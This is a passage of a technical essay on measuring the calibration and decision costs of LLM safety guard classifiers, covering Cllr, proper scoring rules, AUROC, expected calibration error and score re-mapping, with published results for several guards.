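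This plot is more useful than Cllr for an evaluator who has written down a range of θ. It can show that a guard is safe to use for some customers and harmful for others, which a single number can't do.

### Where Cllr falls short

The overconfident guard's Cllr is 0.42, comfortably below 1, so the chatbot's operator could not tell from it that anything was wrong. This is because Cllr gives every θ equal weight in terms of actual cost, and when θ is far from zero, even the better fixed policy has a very low cost, which leaves little to add to the total. When Cllr is expressed as an average of normalised costs, half its weight falls on θ between −0.88 and 0.88, and only 0.7% falls on values at or below the chatbot's.

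This weighting suits some evaluators, such as the school vendor, because about two-thirds of it falls within the vendor's range of −1.4 to 1.4. But a company that only runs chatbots with little abuse would choose its guard almost entirely by results for deployments it doesn't have. Other weightings over θ can correct this. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, treat NIST's 2012 measure as one of them, with all its weight on two thresholds.

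NIST raised a related objection in its 2012 plan. Most different-speaker trials score low enough that any sensible threshold rejects them, yet they strongly influence Cllr. The effect is strong for the calibrated guard, where 96% of the benign items' contribution to Cllr comes from items that the chatbot would correctly let through.

NIST therefore suggested a variant that leaves out all scores below the point where a system misses 10% of same-speaker trials. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) likewise proposed a cost function for low false-alarm rates, the region that matters for intelligence work. Both would suit the chatbot, but NIST's variant would be a poor choice for the children's service and the review queue. For the calibrated guard, it discards every LLR below about 0.7, and both of those deployments have thresholds lower than that.

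Another problem is that one confident error can make Cllr infinite, however good the other scores are. This happens if a guard gives a benign item a score of exactly 1, because the item's LLR is then infinite. Rounding alone can produce such a score. NIST anticipated the rounding problem in 2006, when it advised teams to submit likelihood ratios in floating-point format so that small values wouldn't become zero.

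Even an error with a finite penalty can count for more than it should. For example, a benign item with an LLR of 20 has a penalty of 29 bits, which would raise the calibrated guard's Cllr from 0.24 to about 0.38 in a test with 100 benign items. More than half of this penalty comes from values of θ below −9.2, where even the open release has no customers.

Many evaluators would avoid infinite values by capping the scores, but the result then depends on the cap. Suppose a guard misses 20% of harmful items, flags 10% of benign ones, and always gives a score of 0 or 1. Its Cllr is 1.3 if the scores are capped at 0.002 and 0.998, and 3.0 if they are capped at 0.000001 and 0.999999. Pooling replaces the two scores with LLRs of −1.5 and 2.1, which are the correct values for a verdict with these error rates, and Cllr falls to 0.60. So the guard is quite informative, and its poor Cllr is entirely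 the result of scoring every verdict as certain.

Whether Cllr should penalise such a fault depends on who will use the scores. A well-calibrated guard with a d′ of 2.4 and an equal error rate of 11.5% has a Cllr of 0.39, slightly better than the overconfident guard's 0.42, although its equal error rate is almost twice as high. A deployer who has to use the scores unchanged should prefer the well-calibrated guard, at least for the chatbot, where its normalised cost is 0.85 and the overconfident guard's is 2.4. But a deployer with enough labelled data to discover that the overconfident guard's LLRs are three times too large can divide them by three. That guard is then clearly better, with a Cllr of 0.24 and a normalised cost of 0.63. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of deployer will read the results should publish minimum Cllr next to Cllr.

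## Choosing a proper scoring rule by the deployments it weighs

Cllr averages a guard's costs over all values of θ, using fixed weights. Other proper scoring rules weight deployments differently, so an evaluator who has written down a range of θ can choose or build a rule that weights that range.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the probability p of harm that the guard outputs and on whether the item is harmful. The rule is proper if outputting the true probability q gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other output gives a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the same definition with rewards instead of penalties.

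The Brier score charges (1 − p)² for a harmful item and p² for a benign one. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared difference is zero only when p equals q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking penalties fail this test. One is the distance between the score and the label, which is 1 − p for a harmful item and p for a benign one. The expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. A guard trained on this penalty would minimize it by giving a score of zero to every prompt that is more likely benign than harmful, including most of those that a children's service should flag.

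### A decision cost as a scoring rule

Suppose handling a flagged item costs an operator t, whether or not the item is harmful, and letting a harmful item through costs 1. Measured from a common baseline, as Elkan recommends, a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The earlier threshold rule then becomes p ≥ t, so the cost of a false alarm is also the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

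We can score the guard by the loss from the operator's decision. The loss is 1 − t for a harmful item if p is below t, t for a benign item if p is at or above t, and zero for a correct decision. This rule is proper because reporting the true probability leads the operator to the action with the lower expected loss. It isn't strictly proper, because all values of p on the same side of t lead to the same decision.

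Brümmer and Doddington define a proper scoring rule as the cost of the best decision a user can make with the stated probability. The definition also covers users with more than two options, such as a moderation system that can flag an item, let it through or refer it to a person.

### Every proper rule is a set of weights on thresholds

Adding up the costs of several operators with different thresholds gives another proper rule. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved the converse, and Gneiting and Raftery restate it: under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of such costs. With w(t) for the weight on threshold t,

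penalty for a harmful item = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from p to 1

penalty for a benign item = ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to p

The limits follow from which operators make an error. Every operator with a threshold above p misses a harmful item with score p, and every operator with a threshold at or below p raises a false alarm on a benign item with that score. The rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds, however short.

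Setting w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score:

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)², and ∫ 2t dt from 0 to p = p²

Setting w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t)) cancels one factor in each integral and gives log loss, the penalty that developers minimise when they train most classifiers:

∫ 1/t dt from p to 1 = −log p, and ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt from 0 to p = −log(1 − p)

At equal priors, log loss is Cllr up to a constant factor.

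For any other smooth rule, the weight at t is −H″(t), where H(p) is the expected penalty of a guard that outputs the true probability p. For the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p), so the weight is 2 at every t.

### The same rule can have different weights on paper

These weights assume that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by any positive function of t and dividing the weight by the same function changes the weights but not the scoring rule.

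| Costs at threshold t | Weight behind the Brier score | Weight behind log loss |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm t, miss 1 − t | 2 | 1 / (t(1 − t)) |
| False alarm t / (1 − t), miss 1 | 2(1 − t) | 1 / t |
| False alarm 1, miss (1 − t) / t | 2t | 1 / (1 − t) |
| False alarm 1 / (1 − t), miss 1 / t | 2t(1 − t) | 1 |

Gneiting and Raftery use the costs in the top row, under which the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Brümmer and Doddington use the costs in the bottom row, under which log loss weights all thresholds equally and the Brier score gives more weight to thresholds in the middle. Log loss also has equal weights under the costs in the top row if thresholds are measured in log-odds, so "equal weight on all thresholds" means little unless the author states the costs and the scale.

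The choice of costs is an assumption about what customers have in common. The top row suits customers who all lose the same amount when a harmful item gets through but pay different amounts to handle a flag. The second row suits customers who all gain the same net amount from catching a harmful item. The third suits customers who all consider a false alarm equally bad but differ in how much they want to avoid a miss.

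### Where the Brier score puts its weight

The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally. Half of its weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 9.5% is on thresholds between 0.5% and 10%. That range includes the thresholds for the public chatbot (9.1%) and the children's service (0.99%), and the review queue's threshold is at the lower edge of the range.

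In the earlier example, classifier B's overconfidence doubles the cost for the children's service, but its Brier score is only 4% higher than classifier A's (0.0060 versus 0.0058). About two-thirds of this difference comes from thresholds between 64% and 76%, which suit only operators who consider a false alarm roughly two to three times as bad as a miss.

Log loss separates the two more clearly. B's is 0.038, 48% higher than A's 0.026. But 43% of this difference comes from thresholds below 0.1%, where a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. None of the three deployments has a threshold that low either.

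Evaluators seldom use either rule. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of them, while more than half of the papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy.

### Building a rule for a stated range

The simplest solution is to set the weight to zero outside the range. Flores and colleagues show that this requires no integration. The evaluator moves every score below the lower limit a up to a, moves every score above the upper limit b down to b, and does the same to the labels, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The average cost over thresholds between a and b is then

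[Brier score of clipped scores − Brier score of clipped labels] / (2(b − a))

The paper's theorem omits the 2, although the proof in the appendix includes it. Omitting it doubles every result but doesn't change which guard does best. Equal steps in log-odds get equal weight instead if log loss replaces the Brier score and the log-odds distance between a and b replaces 2(b − a).

The next table shows how much higher B's penalty is than A's.

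| Thresholds weighed | Equal weight on t | Equal weight on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% (Brier score) | 48% (log loss) |
| 0.5% to 10% | 9% | 31% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 78% | 92% |
| 0.99% only | 101% | 101% |

The school vendor's cost ratios of 50 to 200 correspond roughly to the range from 0.5% to 2%. On that range, B is far worse under both versions. On the wider range, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator spreads the weights. Weighting all values of t equally puts nearly three-quarters of the total weight above 3%, where A and B lead to the same decisions.

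Restricting the range of thresholds can also reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, to help decide who should get a preventive drug. Guidelines recommend the drug above a risk threshold somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. One model, which they had modified to use an internal threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), but its Brier penalty within the guideline range was 18% lower than that of the others.

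After clipping, the rule is no longer strictly proper. If the range starts at 0.5%, a guard gets the same score for an item whether it outputs 0.4% or 0.0001%. The score therefore provides no evidence about customers whose thresholds fall outside the range.

### Which traffic the range refers to

A threshold on p applies to traffic with a particular prevalence of harm. If the test set is half harmful and the guard's probabilities account for that mix, the chatbot's threshold changes from 9.1% to 99%, the children's service's to 50%, and the review queue's to 8.7%. Using the range from 0.5% to 10% on this test set would therefore leave out the chatbot and the children's service.

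Stating the range in θ avoids this mistake. The evaluator clips each LLR to the interval from −θ_high to −θ_low, calls the result ℓ, and calculates

average actual cost = [average of log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) over harmful items + average of log(1 + e^ℓ) over benign items − log(1 + e^(θ_low)) − log(1 + e^(−θ_high))] / (θ_high − θ_low)

The first two terms are the sum in Cllr, calculated from clipped LLRs. The next two remove the penalty that a perfect guard would still receive after clipping.

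The guard in the earlier six-item example had a Cllr of 1.00. Over the school vendor's range of −1.4 to 1.4, its average actual cost is 0.319, compared with 0.338 for the better fixed policy at each θ, so this vendor does slightly better with the guard than without it. The benign item that dominated the guard's Cllr is now clipped from an LLR of 2 to 1.4. Clipping also prevents infinite penalties, and the cap follows from the customers' needs.

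*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the cost ratio and averages over a range of prevalences, giving equal weight to equal steps in the log prevalence odds. This suits a vendor whose customers agree about costs but receive different traffic. But the paper's main score measures everything in units of a correctly caught case, so more is at stake where harm is more common. At a cost ratio of 100, the better fixed policy's cost per item is 95 times as high at a prevalence of 5% as at 0.01%, so the high-prevalence end of the open release's range would dominate the average. The paper also offers a rescaled version in which a perfect classifier scores 1 at any prevalence.

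### Shifting the weights without cutting them off

A sharp limit may be hard to justify when customers' costs are vague. Brümmer and Doddington instead shift the weights of a smooth rule. They choose an artificial prevalence, convert each LLR to a probability at that prevalence, and weight the penalties for harmful and benign items accordingly. A lower prevalence gives more weight to stricter thresholds.

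How far the weight moves depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the evaluator sets the prevalence to 1% to match the chatbot, whose LLR threshold is 4.6. On Brümmer and Doddington's cost scale, which stays within a factor of two of normalised cost, the weight for log loss peaks at an LLR threshold of 2.3, half the chatbot's, and the weight for the Brier score peaks at about 3.9. An evaluator who adjusts log loss to the chatbot's prevalence would therefore still put much of the weight on thresholds that are too low for the chatbot.

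Brümmer and Doddington used each rule to fit a straight-line re-mapping of a speaker recogniser's scores, then tested the results on about 80 million trials at NIST's two strict thresholds from 2012. The Brier score and a related asymmetric rule gave lower costs than log loss. The thresholds a rule emphasises matter because a straight line can't make the scores accurate at every threshold. A rule that put even more weight on extreme thresholds than log loss did very badly, because a few outliers had too much influence.

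They warn that their result may not hold for small datasets or other recognisers. Putting most of the weight on a narrow range of thresholds also leaves fewer informative items for fitting a model, which increases the risk of overfitting. Evaluation involves a similar trade-off, because a score that concentrates on a few strict thresholds is more relevant to the chatbot but is estimated from fewer errors.

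### Plotting the costs instead of averaging them

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by showing results at every threshold. In medicine, many use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. These plot net benefit against the threshold t:

net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × t / (1 − t)

The unit of net benefit is one harmful prompt caught with no false alarms. For the children's service, A catches 91 harmful prompts and raises 909 false alarms, each of which subtracts 0.01. Its net benefit is about 82 per 10,000 prompts, compared with 64 for B and 1 for flagging everything. A manager may find this easier to understand than a normalised cost, since it is expressed as a number of harmful prompts caught.

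Assel and colleagues, who favour decision curves, criticised the Brier score in 2017 for averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but argue for restricting the range of thresholds rather than giving up averaging. When they repeated the original comparison, rankings by the restricted Brier score closely followed those by net benefit at a 5% threshold. They also point out that averaged net benefit is hard to interpret, because it treats catching a case as worth the same net amount to people who disagree about how bad an unnecessary treatment is.

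Drummond and Holte's cost curves plot expected cost against the effective prevalence q, which combines prevalence and cost ratio. Each fixed threshold gives a straight line from its false-alarm rate at q = 0 to its miss rate at q = 1, and the lower edge of all these lines gives the minimum cost at each q. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) discusses the area under this optimal curve as a summary measure. If each operator instead calculates a threshold from the guard's LLRs, the area under the resulting curve is the Brier score at equal priors.

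The plot of actual and minimum cost against θ used in speaker recognition shows the same costs, normalised, on a log-odds scale. This is easier to read for rare harms, because a cost curve puts both the chatbot's effective prevalence of 1% and the strict end of the open release, 0.01%, at its extreme left edge.

When two guards' curves cross, the curves alone don't determine which guard to choose. A developer who publishes results for unknown customers can leave the choice open, but one who must pick a single guard needs weights or another decision rule.

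### The weights hidden in AUROC

AUROC seems to avoid the question of weights altogether. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objects that it averages over a different distribution of costs for each classifier. For a calibrated classifier, Flores and colleagues write this as

AUROC = 1 − [average cost at thresholds equal to the classifier's own scores] / (2π(1 − π))

Because A gives 90% of prompts a score of 0.1%, its AUROC puts 90% of the weight on operators with a cost ratio of 999. A's two higher scores put 9% on operators with a ratio of 32 and 1% on those who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. The average cost at these thresholds is 0.00125 per prompt, which gives the AUROC of 0.937 calculated earlier.

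Suppose another calibrated guard doesn't separate the low group from the middle one, and scores all 9,900 of those prompts at 0.36%. Its AUROC puts 99% of the weight on a cost ratio of about 274. Comparing the two AUROCs means judging each guard by a different set of customers, even though the customers' costs don't depend on which guard they use.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the distribution of costs in advance and calculates the classifier's loss at the best threshold for each cost. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommends that researchers report it once with weights based on their own beliefs about costs and once with standard weights. The original standard was a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at a threshold of 50%. The paper replaces it with a distribution that depends on the share of each class and is asymmetric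 when one class is rare.

| Metric | Weight on thresholds from 0.5% to 10%, with 1% harmful | What the evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 9.5% | All thresholds matter equally |
| H-measure, original standard | 2.8% | Equal costs are typical, and operators find the best threshold |
| H-measure, later standard | About 18% | A miss is typically worse in proportion to the rarity of harm, and operators find the best threshold |
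| AUROC of classifier A | 9% | The guard's own scores decide which costs matter |
| Brier score clipped to this range | 100% | No customer has a threshold outside the range |

Log loss has no entry because its total weight is infinite. The standard H-measure is a poor choice for guards because it puts nearly all its weight on kinds of customers that don't exist, although its weights don't depend on the classifier. With weights chosen to match the actual customers, it would be useful for comparing discrimination, but A and B would still get the same score because it uses the best threshold for each.

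Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), defenders of AUROC consider Hand's assumptions unnatural and show that AUROC is consistent under slightly different assumptions that don't require a guess about costs. In one such interpretation, operators decide what share of items to flag. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average of recall minus the false-alarm rate equals AUROC − 0.5, for any guard and any prevalence.

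This reading is coherent, and it fits a team with a fixed number of reviewers better than a reading based on costs does. But a team that can read at most 2% of traffic has no use for an average over all shares up to 100%. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall among the top-scoring K items when the team knows its capacity K.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) offer a more general way to settle such disputes, which is to choose a threshold-setting method based on what the operator will know about its prevalence and costs, and then compare the expected losses. An operator that will calculate thresholds from the guard's probabilities needs actual costs, while one that will tune a threshold on its own labelled data can rely on minimum costs.

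### Guarding against the worst case

A guard can score well on any average over deployments and still leave some operator worse off than having no guard. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that carries over easily to moderation. Half of all prompts are harmful, and a guard that outputs only 0 or 1 classifies 80% of each class correctly. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always outputting 50%. But for an operator with a threshold of 10%, following the guard produces twice the expected loss of flagging everything. The paper proves that no single bounded proper scoring rule can exclude such cases.

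They propose U-calibration error instead. It is the largest amount by which the guard's penalty exceeds the penalty for always stating the prevalence, across all proper rules with values between −1 and 1. Checking only rules with one threshold is nearly enough, since the largest difference over all bounded rules is at most twice the largest over one-threshold rules. In practice, the evaluator can look along the plot of actual cost for the point where the guard does worst compared with the better fixed policy.

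A has no such point. B does worst at a threshold just above 0.1%, where its cost is 3.6 times that of flagging everything. But the absolute difference is only 0.0026 per prompt, because few prompts are harmful and each false alarm carries little weight at that threshold. When harm is rare, an evaluator should therefore look for the highest normalised cost as well as the largest absolute difference.

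Passing this test is a weak guarantee. For the children's service, B has a far lower cost than flagging everything, so its U-calibration error doesn't reveal a problem there, although A's scores would halve the cost. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows how weak the guarantee can be. A guard that assigns 25% to every benign item and 75% to every harmful one has a U-calibration error of zero, but an operator who follows its scores with a threshold of 10% would flag everything, even though correcting the scores would eliminate every error.

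Hu and Wu therefore compare the guard with a corrected version of itself. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain by replacing each score with the actual share of items with that score that are harmful. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated scores. For B, it would include the loss to the children's service. But it doesn't measure discrimination, so a guard that gives every prompt the prevalence as its score would have zero loss.

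Much of the later work on U-calibration concerns forecasters that see each outcome before making the next prediction. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) proves that, with K possible outcomes, the lowest achievable total error over T predictions grows in proportion to √(KT). *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a single algorithm that achieves nearly the √T rate for every bounded proper rule and a log T rate for smooth ones such as the Brier score. Over a million predictions, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

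These guarantees are of limited use for guards because they only ensure performance about as good as that of the best constant probability, and a guard has to do much better than that to be worth running. Operators also rarely learn whether each prompt was harmful. The idea of testing for the worst-served user applies to guards better than the algorithms do.

An evaluator can apply that idea to a stated range by reporting the highest normalised cost within it. For the earlier pair of bell-curve guards, the highest cost on the school vendor's range is 0.25 for the calibrated guard and 0.29 for the overconfident one, so the vendor could safely use either. On the open release's range, the highest costs are at the strict end, where the earlier calculation gave 0.97 for the calibrated guard and 58 for the overconfident one. The maximum suits a developer who doesn't want any customer to be worse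 off, while an average suits one who accepts losses for some customers in return for larger gains for others.

The maximum also depends heavily on the limits of the range, and a maximum at the strict end is hard to measure. The overconfident guard flags 0.6% of benign items there, so about 5,000 benign test items would produce the 30 false alarms needed to show this. The calibrated guard flags about one in 400,000, so confirming its rate with 30 false alarms would take about 12 million items.

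## Finding and repairing miscalibration

The overconfident guard in the last comparison ranks prompts exactly as well as the calibrated one. Dividing its LLRs by three would make the two identical, but a deployer first has to find out that the scores need correcting and by how much. Machine-learning researchers usually look for such errors with a reliability diagram and summarise them as the expected calibration error (ECE).

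### Reading a reliability diagram

To draw the diagram, an evaluator sorts test items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its items that are harmful. Suppose a guard scores 1,000 prompts:

| Score | Prompts | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 4% | 10% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60 | 30% | 35% | 5 | 0.3 |
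| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 340 | 97% | 80% | 17 | 5.8 |

The diagram plots the share of harmful items against the average score, so a calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. This guard's points are above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high ones, which indicates overconfidence. If all the points were on one side, the scores would be too high or too low throughout, as happens when a guard's scores are based on the wrong prevalence.

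ECE is the sum of the last column, or 9.7%:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful − average score|

Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues use a different version of ECE. Instead of comparing the score with the share of harmful items, it compares the guard's confidence in its verdict (the larger of p and 1 − p) with the share of correct verdicts. This version can miss large errors. Suppose a guard scores half its items at 10% and the other half at 90%, but none of the first half and only 80% of the second half are harmful. Every score is 10 points too high, so the first version gives an ECE of 10%. The second version gives zero, because the guard has 90% confidence in every verdict and is right about 90% of them overall. Ferrer and Ramos point out that the second version was designed for problems with many classes and is unnecessary for two.

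### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. If the evaluator put all 1,000 prompts above into one bin, the gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel and ECE would fall from 9.7% to 3.1%. Bins with few items can make ECE too high. In a bin of ten items that each have a 50% chance of being harmful, the share of harmful items differs from 50% by 12 points on average, so even perfectly calibrated scores appear miscalibrated. With 1,000 items in the bin, the average difference is 1.3 points. But the choice of bins doesn't always change the conclusion. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, reports the same ranking of models whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of items.

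A more serious fault is that ECE treats a five-point gap the same anywhere on the scale. If a guard outputs 50% when the true probability is 55%, the error changes the decision only for operators with a cost ratio between 0.82 and 1. If it outputs 0.1% when the true probability is 5.1%, the error changes the decision for every operator with a cost ratio between 19 and 999. Classifier B from the earlier example makes errors at the low end of the scale, and its overconfidence doubles the cost for the children's service even though its ECE is only 0.47%.

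A classifier that always outputs the prevalence has an even lower ECE, at zero, but its cost for the children's service would be nearly three times that of B.

Ferrer and Ramos found a similar failure in a real system that compares voices. Its log loss was almost twice that of a system that ignores its input, and miscalibration caused 99.6% of the loss. The two versions of ECE were 8.6% and 1.8%, which many readers would take to mean that the miscalibration was minor.

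### Calibration loss

Ferrer and Ramos propose measuring miscalibration by repairing it. The evaluator chooses a proper scoring rule, calculates the average penalty, re-maps the scores and calculates the penalty again:

calibration loss = penalty of the original scores − penalty of the re-mapped scores

Dividing the reduction in the penalty by the original penalty gives the share that the repair removes. For B, the best repair is to halve its log-odds, which turns it into A.

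| Penalty | B | B after repair | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0060 | 0.0058 | 4% |
| Log loss | 0.038 | 0.026 | 32% |
| Cost for the children's service | 3,636 | 1,809 | 50% |

The share removed depends on which thresholds the rule weighs.

The gap between Cllr and minimum Cllr is an older version of the same idea, but it uses a re-mapping fitted to the test labels. Ferrer and Ramos recommend fitting the re-mapping on other data, or by cross-validation, in which each part of the test set gets a re-mapping fitted on the rest. They also warn against re-mappings that are too flexible. In a simulation with 400 perfectly calibrated items, replacing each score with the observed share in its bin made the scores worse under cross-validation, so the calibration loss was negative. A re-mapping with few parameters gave a calibration loss near zero, as it should for calibrated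 items. If the re-mapping is too rigid, calibration loss will be too low, but it still measures how much that re-mapping would help.

### Should evaluators report calibration separately?

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration metrics, including their own, are only for diagnosing a system during development, and that proper scores should decide which system is better. A miscalibrated system can give better probabilities than a calibrated one. In one of their image tests, a classifier had a normalised log loss of 0.092, a fifth of it caused by miscalibration, while a rival had 0.101 after recalibration. If an evaluator reports error rate and calibration error separately, readers can't choose between two systems when each is better on one measure, whereas a proper score already includes both.

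The case for reporting calibration separately rests on how operators use guards. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as routers that block some items, pass others and send the rest for review. A confident error lets harm through without review, and correct but low-confidence verdicts fill the review queue. When trained without a calibration term, the UniGuard model was confident enough to handle only 34% to 42% of items in three tests. With the term, it handled 73% to 78%, though its F1 on the items it handled was lower. Many operators also lack the labelled data to correct a vendor's scores, so Liu and colleagues want developers to test calibration whenever they release a guard.

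These are good reasons to test a guard's probabilities, but not to choose ECE over a proper score. An operator who has to use the scores unchanged incurs the actual cost, whether it comes from poor calibration or poor discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. That is right for such an operator, but some of the guard's other users can re-map its scores. Calibration loss and minimum Cllr are both worth publishing for them. Calibration loss estimates what they would gain by labelling some of their traffic. The developer could also publish the re-mapping itself.

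### How badly calibrated guards are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on answers and six of them on prompts. Average ECE on answers ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier, and on prompts from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard. Their appendix shows that the finding of overconfidence does not hold for three of the nine guards, MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis-Guard.

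The averages for prompts are hard to interpret because two of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts. On these, accuracy is the share of prompts that the guard flags, so the result doesn't show whether the guard is overconfident when it flags benign prompts. Without the two sets, the range shrinks to 15.5%–20.7%, and the permissive version of Aegis-Guard replaces WildGuard as the best.

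Jailbreaks made calibration much worse for some guards. For Llama Guard 3, ECE rose from 8.8% on ordinary harmful prompts from HarmBench to 46.2% on HarmBench prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. For WildGuard, it rose from 6.3% to 34.9%. It hardly changed for the first Llama Guard, which was already at 68.1%, and it fell for both versions of Aegis-Guard. Average ECE across the six guards was 50.8% on the jailbreak prompts and 20.5% on the answers to them, so an operator who can check both should trust the prompt score less than the answer score during an attack.

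Liu and colleagues also found that calibration depended on which model wrote the answer. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Part of this variation must be due to chance, since each model contributed only 33 to 69 answers.

More recent guards rank items better, but their probabilities are not always more reliable. Lek and colleagues measured AUPRC on six test sets, and calibration on the same six plus a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The averages were:

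| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6 | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest AUPRC but also the highest ECE of these six. It also made many more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did.

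Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, and higher even than the 0.69 of a guard that always answers 50%. An error made with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.6, and one made with 99.9999% confidence has a log loss of 13.8, but the two affect ECE almost equally. A small number of nearly certain errors could therefore explain the difference, and they would matter most to operators with extreme thresholds.

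Some of Qwen3Guard's ECE probably comes from its strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation set, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% and an F1 of 66.1, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5% and 78.8. The Qwen team found about the same F1 gap between strict and loose mode for its largest model. The same guard can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on how an evaluator treats the "controversial" label.

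Unfamiliar inputs also cause miscalibration. Pham and colleagues tested six public guards on logs of AI agents' actions and on policies written by users. Each guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three test sets. Much of this comes from wrong verdicts, because a guard that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate. On the agent logs, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 49% and an F1 of 9.8, so it apparently missed almost all the harmful logs.

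### Ways to re-map the scores

The two simplest repairs stretch or shift the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling fits only a, usually written as 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature of 2 halves all log-odds, which corrects B exactly. B's middle score rises from 0.1% to 3%, and the children's service flags that group again. But a score of 50% stays at 50% at every temperature, so this method can't correct scores that are too high throughout. For example, if a guard was calibrated for a half-harmful mix and only 1% of prompts are harmful, its log-odds should all be lowered by 4.6, which temperature scaling can't do.

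Affine scaling, or Platt scaling, also fits b. It usually chooses a and b to minimise log loss on labelled items, which is logistic regression with the log-odds as the only input. It can repair overconfidence and a wrong prevalence together, but not a guard that is overconfident only at high scores, because it applies the same linear change to the whole scale.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm from the earlier six-item example. It can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the items, but with few labels it fits chance patterns.

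| Method | Numbers fitted | What it corrects | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Log-odds too large or too small by a constant factor | Scores that are all too high or all too low |
| Affine scaling | 2 | A constant factor and a constant shift | Errors that vary along the scale |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Any distortion that keeps the order | Wrong order |

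Affine scaling, which adjusts scores using only two numbers, a scale and a shift, is often enough to repair miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos had GPT-2, an early language model, judge whether sentences were positive or negative after seeing four examples. Its normalised log loss was 1.07, slightly worse than ignoring the input. Affine scaling reduced the loss to 0.40. Isotonic regression did only slightly better, at 0.385, even though it was fitted on the test data. Affine scaling also cut the error rate by more than three-quarters, because the shift moved many scores to the correct side of 50%.

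The labelled items used for the repair should not come from the guard's training data. Ferrer and Ramos explain that a model's scores usually look well calibrated on items it was trained on, which is weak evidence that they are well calibrated on new ones. The items should also resemble the deployment's traffic, since a repair fitted on different traffic may fail in that deployment.

### What the repairs achieved

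Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and shifts all scores so that the blank input would get 50%. Batch calibration makes a similar shift based on the average probability over a batch of unlabelled items. Both change only b. The next table shows their ECE results, averaged over guards.

| Test items | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
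|---|---|---|---|---|
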